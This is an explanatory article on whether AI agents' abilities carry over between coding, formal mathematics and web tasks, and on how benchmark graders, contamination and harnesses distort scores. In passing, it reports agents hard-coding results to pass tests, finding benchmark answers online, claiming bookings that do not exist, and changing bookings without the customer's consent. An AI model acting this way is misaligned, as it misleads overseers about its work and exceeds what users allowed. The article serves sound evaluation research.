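# How AI agents' capabilities transfer across coding, mathematics and web tasks

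## What an AI agent is and what it means for an ability to transfer

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in a loop. It chooses an action, observes the result, and continues until the task ends. Agents write software, prove theorems and operate websites, and one model often does all three. An ability transfers if a model that shows it in one of these kinds of work can also use it in the others.

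Much of the evidence on agents comes from software and mathematics, where a computer can easily check an answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, tracks agents' progress by the complexity of the software tasks they can complete, which doubles about every seven months. Forecasters often extend such trends in the time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability) to office work, research or cyberattacks. But Bengio and colleagues call present capabilities "jagged", because leading systems solve some very hard problems and fail at some simpler ones. A jump in coding scores is an early warning about other kinds of task if abilities carry over. Otherwise, it may mislead a forecaster about web work, and a safety test that covers only code may miss what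 a model can do elsewhere.

### The agent loop

Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* separates agents from workflows. In a workflow, programmers fix the order of the steps in advance and the model carries out each one, whereas in an agent the model chooses each step based on the result of the last. An agent also needs software around the model to supply its prompts, tools, memory and control loop. This software is called the harness, though some researchers call it the scaffold. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together.

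Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, write the agent's task as a tuple of six parts, (U, S, A, O, T, R). U is the set of possible instructions, S the possible states, A the actions open to the agent and O the observations it can receive. T is the rule that gives the next state from the current state and the action, and R is the reward, a score between 0 and 1 at the end. An episode starts with one instruction u. The agent produces some reasoning and an action, the environment returns an observation, and this repeats until the agent completes the task or runs out of turns. In their training runs the limit was 10 turns for an online shop and 30 for a simulated household. The full record of an episode is its trajectory:

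τ = {u, (a₀, o₀), (a₁, o₁), …, (a_T, o_T)}

In this version the "state" is simply everything the agent has done and seen so far. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models*, object that this common habit confuses the agent's memory with the condition of the world. They keep the two apart, and a booking site shows why: its database may hold a fare rule that the agent never looked up. They also split each step in two. Given the history h, the agent first produces a thought z and then an action a, so that

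π(z, a | h) = π_reason(z | h) × π_exec(a | h, z)

The probability of a particular thought and action is the probability of the thought given the history, multiplied by the probability of the action given the history and the thought. Only the action directly affects the environment.

### One agent, three tasks

Suppose one model gets three jobs. The first is to repair a calendar program that loses every event on 29 February. The model sees the bug report, the files it opens and the output of the commands it runs. It can search the code, edit it and run the tests that come with it. When the model stops, the grader runs tests that the model has never seen. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug reports, works roughly this way. A fix counts only if the failing tests now pass and the tests that passed before still do.

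The second job is to prove, in a language such as Lean, that if n² is even, then n is even. A computer checks every step. The agent sees the statement and, after each attempt, either an acceptance or an error message listing what remains to be proved. It can write proof steps, search a library of known results and try again. Because the proof checker verifies the proof, whoever set the task only has to check that the agent didn't change the statement or fill a gap with a placeholder.

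In the third, a customer wants Friday's flight moved to Saturday morning for at most $50 extra. The agent sees one web page at a time, as text or as a screenshot, and it can click, type, go back or write to the customer. The grader should check the airline's database because, as Anthropic notes, an agent can announce a booking that doesn't exist. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) scores simulated airline and shop customer service this way, though its agents call database tools instead of clicking through pages. The final database has to match the one correct outcome exactly, and the agent's messages have to contain any facts the customer asked for. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can still pass if it makes the right change without first getting the customer's consent.

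The three jobs differ in how well the agent can check its work before it finishes. With the lemma, it can consult the real grader as often as its budget allows, and a failed attempt does almost no harm. With the calendar bug, its own tests only approximate the hidden ones. With the website booking, there may be nothing to test against, and one wrong click can cancel a ticket. An agent that has learned to guess, check and guess again will do well at the lemma and probably fairly well at the bug, but it may do real damage to the booking. So if its success rate is lower on the third job than on the first two, the cause may be weak reasoning, but the agent may also read web pages badly or have a habit that suits only the other environments.

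### Five abilities

To get behind the bare success rate, researchers divide an agent's work into abilities. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, list these five, along with perception:

- Reasoning is working out what follows from the information at hand before acting on it.
- Planning is choosing and ordering a sequence of actions that should reach the goal.
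- Tool use is deciding when to call an outside program, which one to call and how to write the call.
- Memory is deciding what information to keep, when to bring it back and what to discard.
- Self-improvement is changing one's own notes, tools, code or weights after some episodes so that later ones go better.

All five can appear in the calendar job. The agent reasons from the missing events to a faulty leap-year rule, plans to reproduce the bug before editing anything, calls the test runner, and keeps track of the files it has read. It would show self-improvement if it then saved a note about checking unusual dates and the note helped it next week.

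Researchers draw the boundaries between abilities differently. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) defines tool use as calling a single tool and treats choosing a sequence of tools as planning. Zhang and colleagues count an agent as improving itself if it criticises and rewrites its answer within one session, while the survey by Liu, Wei and colleagues uses "self-evolution" only for changes that last from one episode to the next. "Planning" scores from two benchmarks may therefore measure different things, which would make them hard to compare across domains.

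### One success, or success every time

A model's output varies from run to run, so an agent that fixes the bug today may fail tomorrow. Three measures deal with this:

- pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced for work that needs consistency, is the chance that all k succeed.

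Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p = 0.7, and let k = 4. Then pass@1 is 0.70, pass@4 (the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds) is 1 − 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.99, and pass^4 (the chance that all four succeed) is 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24. Pass@4 is the natural measure for the lemma, since the proof checker will pick out a correct attempt, while an airline would care about pass^4 because it needs the agent to succeed every time.

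This arithmetic works for a single task but can be badly wrong for an average over many. Suppose one agent has a 70% chance of solving each task in a benchmark, and another always solves seven tasks in ten and never solves the other three. Both have a pass@1 of 0.70, but the first has a pass^4 of 0.24 and the second a pass^4 of 0.70. Real agents fall between these two. GPT-4o, a strong model in 2024, solved about 61% of the shop tasks in τ-bench on a single attempt and about 25% of them eight times out of eight. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, the second figure would have been about 2%, so it must have solved a good share of the tasks almost every time and been unreliable on the rest.

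To estimate these quantities, an evaluator runs each task n times and counts the c successes. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, the estimates for one task are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)  and  pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and the evaluator then averages over tasks. It is tempting to put the observed success rate straight into 1 − (1 − p)^k, but *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this comes out too low on average. The same shortcut makes pass^k too high. With seven successes in ten attempts, the proper estimate of pass^4 is 35/210, or about 0.17, where the shortcut gives 0.24.

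Newer models are better but still fail many tasks. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 323 tasks in imitations of real products, including a meeting-booking service. The best model, Kimi-K3, averaged 73.8% over three attempts, but even the strongest models succeeded all three times on fewer than 60% of tasks.

### What training does to a model

Two kinds of further training are common in work on transfer. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples, which may be single answers or whole trajectories from a person or another model. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the actions in higher-scoring attempts more likely. Formally, training adjusts the model's weights θ to raise the expected reward, J(θ) = E[R(τ)], where R(τ) is the grader's score for trajectory τ.

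A popular method, group relative policy optimization, compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the agent tries to fix the calendar bug eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the steps in the two successful runs more likely, including any that didn't contribute to the success. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

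In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) started with a model that almost never succeeded in SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. A long run of reinforcement learning there left its success rate near zero, so they had to fine-tune it on expert demonstrations before reinforcement learning. But according to Zhang and colleagues, a model that has learned fixed patterns of tool use by imitation adapts poorly to unfamiliar errors. Reinforcement learning can overcome this, but it also strengthens any behavior the grader accepts, such as changing a booking without consent.

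### Three questions about transfer

People use "transfer" for at least three different things.

Transfer can mean that the same models lead in every domain. A researcher tests for this transfer across models by giving many models the same coding, mathematics and web benchmarks and checking whether those that score higher on one also score higher on the others. This pattern doesn't explain why the same models lead. A company with more computing power and better data can train its model separately for code, proofs and browsing, and that model would then lead in all three even if practice at code did nothing for browsing.

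Whether training in one domain *changes* performance in another is a causal question that needs an experiment. A researcher can, for example, train one copy of a model on bug fixing, leave another copy unchanged, and test both on booking flights. The difference between their scores is transfer by training, and it can be negative.

The remaining question is whether notes or tools that an agent made in one domain help it in another, without any change to its weights. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, had GPT-5-mini write notes on its attempts at six coding benchmarks. For each benchmark, they put the three most relevant notes from the other five benchmarks into the agent's prompt. With the most abstract kind of note, the average pass@3 rose from 52.3% to 56.0%, and general lessons helped more than raw logs of commands. All six benchmarks test programming, so the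 result is little evidence of whether a note from the calendar job would help with a booking.

Studies with wider gaps between domains measure different things. In *GDPevo* (2026), an agent learns skills from one kind of business task and is then tested on another kind without further learning. With one way of writing the skills, half of the cross-domain pairings gained, by up to 6.5 percentage points, and the worst lost 1 point. *From Memory to Skills* (2026) reports gains in all six of its pairings, averaging 3.93 points, but its agent brought its old notes into the new domain and continued learning there. Some of the gain may come from its having more total experience than the agent it was compared with.

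Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. For example, a note such as "run the existing tests before you edit" can help an agent in a second repository without any change to the model.

### New tasks and new environments

All three questions also depend on how much the other domain differs from the training domain. Liu, Guan and colleagues formally distinguish in-domain tests from cross-domain tests. For an in-domain test, the researcher splits each environment's tasks into two non-overlapping sets, trains the model on one and tests it on the other. For a cross-domain test, the researcher splits the environments themselves and tests the model in environments that were absent from training, called held-out environments. Liu, Guan and colleagues count a move from shopping on Amazon to shopping on eBay as in-domain, and a move from shopping to mathematics as cross-domain.

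After training on the calendar repository, another bug in the same repository is a new task, and the airline's website is a held-out environment. A repository in a different programming language, with the same command line, is harder to classify. According to Xi and colleagues, environments can differ in the background knowledge a task needs, the form of the observations and the set of available actions. Saying which of these changed is more informative than arguing over the label. The distinction between new tasks and held-out environments matters when reading the literature because, according to Liu, Guan and colleagues, much of the published evidence that reinforcement learning "generalizes" comes from in-domain tests.

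## Choosing tasks and checking whether they were done

Comparing an agent's work on the calendar repository with its work on the airline's website means comparing two scores, and each score depends on which tasks someone chose and how a grader decided whether the agent had done them. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) set two conditions. A task is valid if an agent can solve it when, and only when, it has the ability the task is meant to measure. The check on the outcome is valid if it passes all successful work and nothing else, but an agent can satisfy some graders without doing the task. They turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven failed the first condition, seven failed the second, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting their results.

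A grader can pass work that failed (a wrong pass) or fail work that succeeded (a wrong fail). Because wrong passes raise a score and wrong fails lower it, the two can offset each other, and the score can look reasonable even when the grader makes many mistakes of both kinds.

A task that every model solves can't separate good models from better ones, and neither can an impossible task. Impossible tasks are harder to notice because they look like very hard ones until a person tries to solve them. Few benchmark developers check their tasks thoroughly. *ShellBench* (2026) lists 26 other agent benchmarks and finds that only seven report that at least two people checked every task.

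### Hidden tests for code

Each SWE-bench task starts from a bug report that the maintainers of an open-source Python project had already resolved. The agent gets the report and a copy of the repository at the commit just before the fix. As in the calendar job, hidden tests check that the bug is gone and that nothing else broke.

The maintainers wrote those tests to check their own fix, so the tests may reject a correct fix that looks different. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, only a particular implementation could pass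 the tests. For example, one test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails at once. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behavior that the description left out. One task's description mentions a single bug, but its tests check for three.

That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, and OpenAI didn't audit 362 of the tasks. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

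Some models did pass tasks of this kind, though, because of contamination (the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data). GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some tasks. An overly strict test therefore partly measures whether a model has seen the repository's later history. OpenAI has stopped reporting the benchmark, and the research group Epoch AI labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

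Hidden tests also pass bad fixes. If the agent repairs the calendar by adding a special case for 2028, and the only new test creates an event on 29 February 2028, the patch passes but the program will fail again in 2032. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis in which agents passed 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without a correct patch. *SWE-ABS* (2026) adds tests designed to break plausible but wrong patches, and reports that about one in five "solved" patches is wrong. Nearly half of the errors are faulty logic, and 29% are fixes that cover the main case but miss related ones. The 5.2% and one-in-five figures have different denominators (tasks and passing patches), but the stronger tests probably explain much of the difference. Any such rate is a minimum, because an auditor can find only the wrong passes that a better test exposes.

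OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. Its tasks are longer, and 731 of them are public. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Agents investigated them and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks). A separate review by five engineers per task put the number at 249 (34.1%). The unflagged tasks did not receive the same scrutiny.

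The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the broken 30% of tasks were all impossible, no model could have scored above 70%. Some of those tasks must be too easy to pass, or the models must be guessing or remembering requirements they weren't given. According to Morph (2026), a vendor's blog, the highest score reported by October was 89.9%, for Claude Opus 5.5. The top model on Scale AI's leaderboard, where every model runs in the same harness, had 61.5%. These are different models, so the gap can't be attributed to the harness alone. A score near 90% on a benchmark with this many faults gives little idea of how much room for improvement is left.

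### Tasks in a terminal

Terminal-Bench gives the agent a command line in an isolated container and a task, such as repairing a database, training a small model or writing a formal proof. The grader checks only the agent's final result. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench's software has copied the agent's final files into a second container and run the tests there, so the team can correct a faulty test and regrade old attempts without paying to run the agents again.

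In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited version 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. Some instructions were too specific, some tests were too loose, and some environments had changed because they relied on outside software. After the repairs, scores for 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the order of the agents hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). The old version was therefore good enough for choosing a coding agent, but not for comparing coding with web work, because that comparison depends on the scores themselves rather than the order of the agents.

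The repaired version is now close to saturation. Claude Opus 5.5 led it with 87.64% on 1 October 2026, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), and Vals no longer runs it on new models. Scores spread out again on the harder tasks in version 3.0, where Claude Fable 5 scored 33.8%, compared with 83.8% on version 2.1. Since the same model was working in a terminal both times, the 50-point drop came from the choice of tasks.

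For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's team removed eight tasks, leaving 66, and fixed 19. It gave agents eight hours for each task. The team removed two of the eight because they were saturated, which it defines as every model in the latest generation solving the task five times out of five. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. The best score has roughly doubled since version 3.0, but part of the rise may come from the repairs and the longer time limits. Version 4.1, with the same tasks and updated tests, is already out.

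### Answers, written proofs and Lean

Mathematics has three common graders, and the even-square lemma from earlier can illustrate them all.

The easiest way to check a mathematics task is to ask for a final answer and compare it with a stored one. A lemma has no final answer, so it has to be turned into a question such as "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 have an even square?" An agent that tries the first six numbers, guesses the pattern and answers 50 gets full marks without proving anything. Zhu and colleagues recommend tasks that an agent can't pass by guessing. They cite FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems whose answers, such as large integers, are almost impossible to guess. An agent can still reach a correct answer to such problems through a shortcut it hasn't proved.

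Answer matching also marks some correct answers wrong, usually because of formatting. The program that extracts the answer may look for it only after the word "Answer:", or may not treat 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding that such assumptions lower measured performance by 5.3%. That is a small error for a model scoring near 50%, but it could reverse the ranking of two models scoring above 90%.

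A written proof has to be graded by a reader, who may be a mathematician or another model. The reader can give credit for a good idea that contains a small mistake, which an answer key can't do. But the reader may also accept "it clearly follows" in place of the hardest step, or mark down a valid argument because its approach is unfamiliar. Two readers can reasonably disagree about how much detail a proof needs, for instance whether the agent may assume that every whole number is either even or odd.

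Proof checkers such as Lean remove that disagreement. Barring bugs in the checker, a complete proof that Lean accepts is a valid proof of the formal statement. But the formal statement may not mean what its author intended. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a formula copied carelessly from a textbook can become a different claim. If the assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, and the agent can prove the theorem in a few lines. A person who understands the mathematics still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, but not the proof.

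An agent also fails a Lean check when it can't express good mathematics in Lean. A low Lean score may therefore reflect poor command of Lean or gaps in Lean's library.

A proof checker needs no answer key, so it can grade work on problems that nobody has solved. Some of the AI proofs of open problems in 2026 came with Lean versions. These successes don't give a success rate, because nobody drew the problems as a sample and failed attempts often go unreported. Scores on fixed sets of tasks can still be low. In Terminal-Bench-Science, agents carry out research workflows in a terminal and are graded with tests. According to Terminal-Bench, Claude Fable 5 led the mathematical sciences in the first release with 33.3%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 31.4%. These scores don't measure mathematical ability in general, because running a long computation and delivering the right files is a different job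 from finding a proof.

### Checking the state of a copied website

Tests on real websites are hard to repeat because the sites change. WebArena avoids this by using its own copies of a shop, a shop's administration pages, a forum, a code-hosting site, a map and Wikipedia. The evaluator resets the sites, lets the agent work, and then checks the result. For a question, the evaluator compares the agent's reply with a stored answer by requiring an exact match, searching the reply for the answer, or using a model to help. If the task is to change something, the evaluator inspects the resulting page or database.

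The wrong passes come mainly from the loose text comparison. An agent can pass by giving the stored answer among a lot of irrelevant material. WebArena's developers also hadn't measured the judging model's accuracy. Zhu and colleagues estimate that these problems inflate scores by 1.4–5.2%.

Errors in the other direction seem to be larger. Some stored answers are wrong. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on a web agent, lists corrections to 71 tasks, including one where the answer key listed 24 orders instead of 21. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reports a review of 229 tasks that three strong agents had all failed. About 134 of them had a wrong answer, an ambiguous instruction or a faulty check. These flawed tasks make up about a fifth of the 684 tasks considered, so even a perfect agent would score only around 80%.

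In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had people review every GPT-5.5 run that the grader had marked as failed on a 165-task version of the benchmark. In each of the four settings tested, the grader had missed between 9 and 14 real successes, which lowered the score by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. Counting these successes raised the score in the best setting from 30.91% to 38.18%. The reviewers didn't recheck the passes, so the correction could only raise the scores.

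Their results also show how grading errors can create a false effect. With one memory aid, GPT-5.5 was graded as passing 49 tasks when it had 15 steps and only 43 when it had 25, so extra steps seemed to make the agent worse. After human review the totals were 58 and 57, which means grading errors caused nearly all of the original difference.

*WebArena Verified* addresses many of these faults. Its developers audited all 812 original tasks, replaced the loose text matching with comparisons suited to the type of answer, and added checks of the database after changes. The agent must reply in fixed fields. According to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation, these include a status such as "not found" or "permission denied", where the old version used a general "N/A". On the one agent tested, the new checks reduced wrongly recorded failures by about 11%. Even copied sites can become unavailable,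 however. *Web$hell* (2026) reports results on only 789 of the 812 tasks because the Wikipedia data for the other 23 could no longer be downloaded.

*WebArena-Pro* has more variety, with 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications, some of which involve audio or video. The best reported score is 37.0%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro with a limit of 50 steps. That model is well behind the current ones, which may score higher and so have less room for improvement on the benchmark.

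### Judging agents on live websites

Online-Mind2Web tests agents on live websites, such as an airline's, where evaluators cannot check the site's database to see whether a task was done. It instead uses a model called WebJudge to evaluate the agent's trajectory. WebJudge lists the task's key requirements, scores each screenshot for relevance, and then uses the most relevant screenshots and the list of actions to decide whether the agent succeeded.

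In one comparison WebJudge agreed with people 85.7% of the time, but that average doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, found that WebJudge passed at least 22% of the runs that people had marked as failures. The judge from WebVoyager, an older benchmark, passed at least 45%. It sees the agent's final message and the screenshots but not the full list of actions, so it may pass a run because the agent confidently reports a booking. It can also easily miss the one screenshot in a long trajectory that shows Sunday instead of Saturday.

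Rosset and colleagues built a judge that picks out the most relevant screenshots for each requirement, and it wrongly passed only 1–8% of failures. It also gives separate verdicts on how well the agent acted and on whether the user got what they asked for. If a user asks for a Saturday flight that is sold out, a careful agent can do well on the first and fail the second. Separate verdicts are useful for studying transfer, because a failure caused by a sold-out flight is not evidence about whether the agent's abilities carried over.

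Judges have similar trouble outside the browser. *VeriCUA* (2026) reports that a model judging screenshots passed 15.4% of failed attempts on a simulated phone and 27.9% on a desktop computer. A judge that inspects the application before writing its checks cut these rates to 7.7% and 13.9%, but it gave no verdict in about a fifth of cases, which a person would have to settle.

Changes to live websites can also break a grader that used to work. Zhu and colleagues found that such changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks in OSWorld, a desktop benchmark. This lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

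### Fixed criteria with open answers

Many web tasks have no single right answer. A person looking for a studio to rent would be happy with any of several, and the available studios change every week. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines success before the agent starts but leaves the solution open. Its 77 tasks have an average of 7.6 criteria each. In the studio task, the agent can recommend one to three properties, but it must calculate every monthly cost correctly, stay under the price limits, and support each rent and availability date with the property's own listing page.

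Each criterion goes to one of three checks:

- Ordinary code checks arithmetic, consistency and file formats.
- A model compares factual claims with the current version of the web pages that the agent cites.
- A model uses a written scale from 1 to 5 to judge qualities such as whether the recommendation weighs the user's trade-offs.

The final judge (GPT-5.4 in the published results) receives the findings of the first two checks and scores every part of the work. The agent passes if its weighted total is at least 85% and no part scores below 3. It can pass despite failing a check, so work containing a wrong claim may be accepted if the judge rates the error as minor.

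Huang and colleagues tested this grader more thoroughly than most. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On whether a page supports a claim, agreement was 0.709 between the model and human annotators and 0.810 between two people. On the 1-to-5 scores, the figures were 0.628 and 0.642, so the model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. The scale itself is less reassuring, since two careful people still disagreed fairly often. When the researchers planted errors in finished work, such as a changed price, the grader caught 90.7% of them.

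Delays in grading cause more correct work to be marked as failed. When the researchers graded the same finished work again after 30 days, the average score fell from 68.98% to 61.42% because prices and other details on the cited pages had changed. New runs graded promptly showed no such decline. A fair comparison therefore requires grading every agent's work soon after the agent finishes.

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 share the top score in the November 2026 paper, each passing 42 of the 77 tasks (54.55%). Across all 23 combinations of model, harness and settings, 32.30% of runs passed. Among the strongest models, the most common research error was claiming more than the cited page supported, which usually lowered the score by one point. Much of the gap between the top score and 100% therefore depends on how strict the pass mark is.

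### How two graders create a false gap

The best scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (67%) and EverydayBench (55%) don't by themselves show that agents are better at terminal work than at everyday web tasks. One benchmark's tasks may be harder than the other's, and the comparison can mislead even when the tasks are equally hard.

Suppose an agent really completes 50 out of 100 coding tasks and 50 out of 100 web tasks. The hidden tests for the code accept 80% of correct fixes and 10% of wrong ones. The judge for the web tasks accepts 90% of successes and 22% of failures, and 22% is the lowest false-positive rate that Rosset and colleagues report for WebJudge.

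| | Coding | Web |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks really completed | 50 | 50 |
| Successes that the grader passes | 40 | 45 |
| Failures that the grader passes | 5 | 11 |
| Reported score | 45% | 56% |

The agent appears to be 11 points better on the web, although it is equally good at both. In general, if s is the true success rate, a the share of successes that the grader passes and b the share of failures that it passes, then

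reported score = s × a + (1 − s) × b

A researcher who knows a and b can calculate the true rate as (reported score − b) / (a − b). This gives (0.45 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.50 for coding and (0.56 − 0.22) / 0.68 = 0.50 for the web.

Estimating a and b requires checking a random sample of both passes and fails in each domain. Most of the audits above looked mainly at failures or at tasks that already looked suspicious, so their error rates can't be used directly in the formula.

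Changes in a score are somewhat safer to rely on than the score itself. If training raises the agent's true success rate on web tasks from 50% to 60%, its reported score rises by 6.8 points, which understates the gain but is in the right direction. This holds only if a and b stay the same. If training also teaches the agent to write more convincing final messages, a judge that reads them may pass more failures, raising the web score even if the agent completes no more bookings.

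## Fixing the harness, the interface and the budget

Even with perfect grading, an agent's score depends on its harness as well as its model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness. A researcher who tests coding in one harness and web tasks in another could easily mistake a harness effect of that size for a difference in the model's ability at the two kinds of task.

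### What a harness controls

In the flight-booking job, the model never touches the airline's website directly. The harness shows it each page, reads its reply and carries out the click. Whoever builds the harness has to settle several things:

- The system prompt holds the standing instructions, such as "ask the customer before you pay".
- The tools determine what the model can do and how it must phrase a request. One harness offers a command line, and another offers separate commands for reading and editing files.
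- The observations may be complete or shortened. A long test log can fill the context window, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once.
- Retry rules cover malformed commands and crashed browsers.
- Limits cap the number of steps, the time or the money.
- A stopping rule ends the run, either as soon as the model declares itself finished or after some further check.

The tools and observations together make up the agent's interface to its environment.

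Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two versions of one coding harness. The plain version kept the whole conversation in context and ended the run when the context window was full, even if the fix was unfinished. Once the window was half full, the other version kept the four newest tool results whole and cut older ones down to their beginning and end. It also prompted the model to try something else when the model kept repeating a failing command, and it corrected a few predictable command errors.

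With a context window of 20,480 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) and 480 seconds per task, a small Qwen model fixed 43 of 169 SWE-bench Verified bugs in the plain version and 72 in a version with several rules changed. With a window of 262,144 tokens, the two versions did about equally well. The changes made a large difference only with the smaller window, and it isn't clear which of them helped because they were tested together.

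Trimming can also do damage. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks involving files, records and code. They inspected 237 runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in a harness called Nanobot. In 38 of those runs, Nanobot replaced some tool results with a notice before the model had seen those results.

Some models work poorly in some harnesses. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 65.1 points out of 100 in the OpenCode harness but 25.9 in Goose, partly because it kept calling a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have. Other models read the files through Goose's command line instead. Qwen's failure to adapt is a real weakness, but its Goose score alone would suggest that it can't do the underlying work, which it can do in OpenCode.

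### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. Three benchmarks cover web work (Online Mind2Web, AssistantBench and GAIA), and two cover coding (a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, and USACO's programming contests). Three cover science (CORE-Bench Hard, ScienceAgentBench and SciCode), and one covers customer service (τ-bench's airline tasks). Shared software launched the runs on hundreds of virtual machines and recorded every model call and its cost.

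Most benchmarks had their own agent harness. On three of them, the researchers also tried a "generalist" harness, which used the same general-purpose tools and prompts on each.

Models usually scored higher in the specialized harnesses than in the generalist one. This was true in 11 of 12 comparisons on the SWE-bench tasks, where the specialized harness was SWE-Agent, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard. But some models gained much more than others. Claude Opus 4.1 went from 42% in the generalist harness to 54% in SWE-Agent, while o4-mini at low effort went from 6% to 54%, which closed a 36-point gap between them. OpenAI's o3 went from 0% to 46%. Since it could fix nearly half the bugs in SWE-Agent, its zero mostly reflects a bad fit with the generalist harness.

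Web tasks show a similar pattern. On Online Mind2Web, all the Claude models did better in Browser-Use, a browser automation harness, while most of OpenAI's did better in SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40% in Browser-Use and 37% in SeeAct, while GPT-5 scored 32% in Browser-Use and 42% in SeeAct. Costs differed even more than scores. Claude Sonnet 4's run in Browser-Use cost $1,577, while GPT-5's slightly better run in SeeAct cost $171.

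On eight of the nine benchmarks, a cheaper run did at least as well as the most expensive one. The average cost of a run also varies between domains, from $13 on ScienceAgentBench to $452 on Online Mind2Web. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected testing it to cost about $20,000. Web results may therefore cover fewer models than coding results do.

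The researchers also used a language model to search 2,184 trajectories from four benchmarks for behavior that scores don't show. In eight cases, an agent had found the benchmark's answers online. On CORE-Bench and SciCode, some agents hard-coded plausible results to pass the tests. One agent booked a flight with the wrong credit card and scored zero, the same score it would have received for giving up.

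Other problems came from the harnesses and benchmarks:

- τ-bench's official "few-shot" harness, which puts worked examples in the prompt, had included real test tasks among them. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on those runs and had to discard them.
- AssistantBench tells agents to leave the answer blank if they can't find it, but its harness asked them to set a flag instead. Some agents wrote an explanation in the answer field, and the grader marked it as a wrong answer.
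- In roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file. Nobody knows how many of those tasks it would otherwise have completed.

Even the model can change without notice. Kapoor and colleagues found that one provider had put a newer version of DeepSeek R1 behind the same name, and that another could serve the same model at different numerical precisions from one call to the next. They ran most configurations only once because of the cost, so small gaps on the leaderboard are weak evidence of real differences.

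### How two models change places

*ShellBench* tests harnesses more systematically. Its November 2026 version covered 12 models and 53,100 attempts, and a December revision expanded it to 19 models and 84,600 attempts. The 100 tasks are everyday ones, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting emails and saved web pages. Nearly every model ran in all five harnesses at three effort settings, with three attempts per task in each combination. GPT-6 Astra had the best average, 62.5%.

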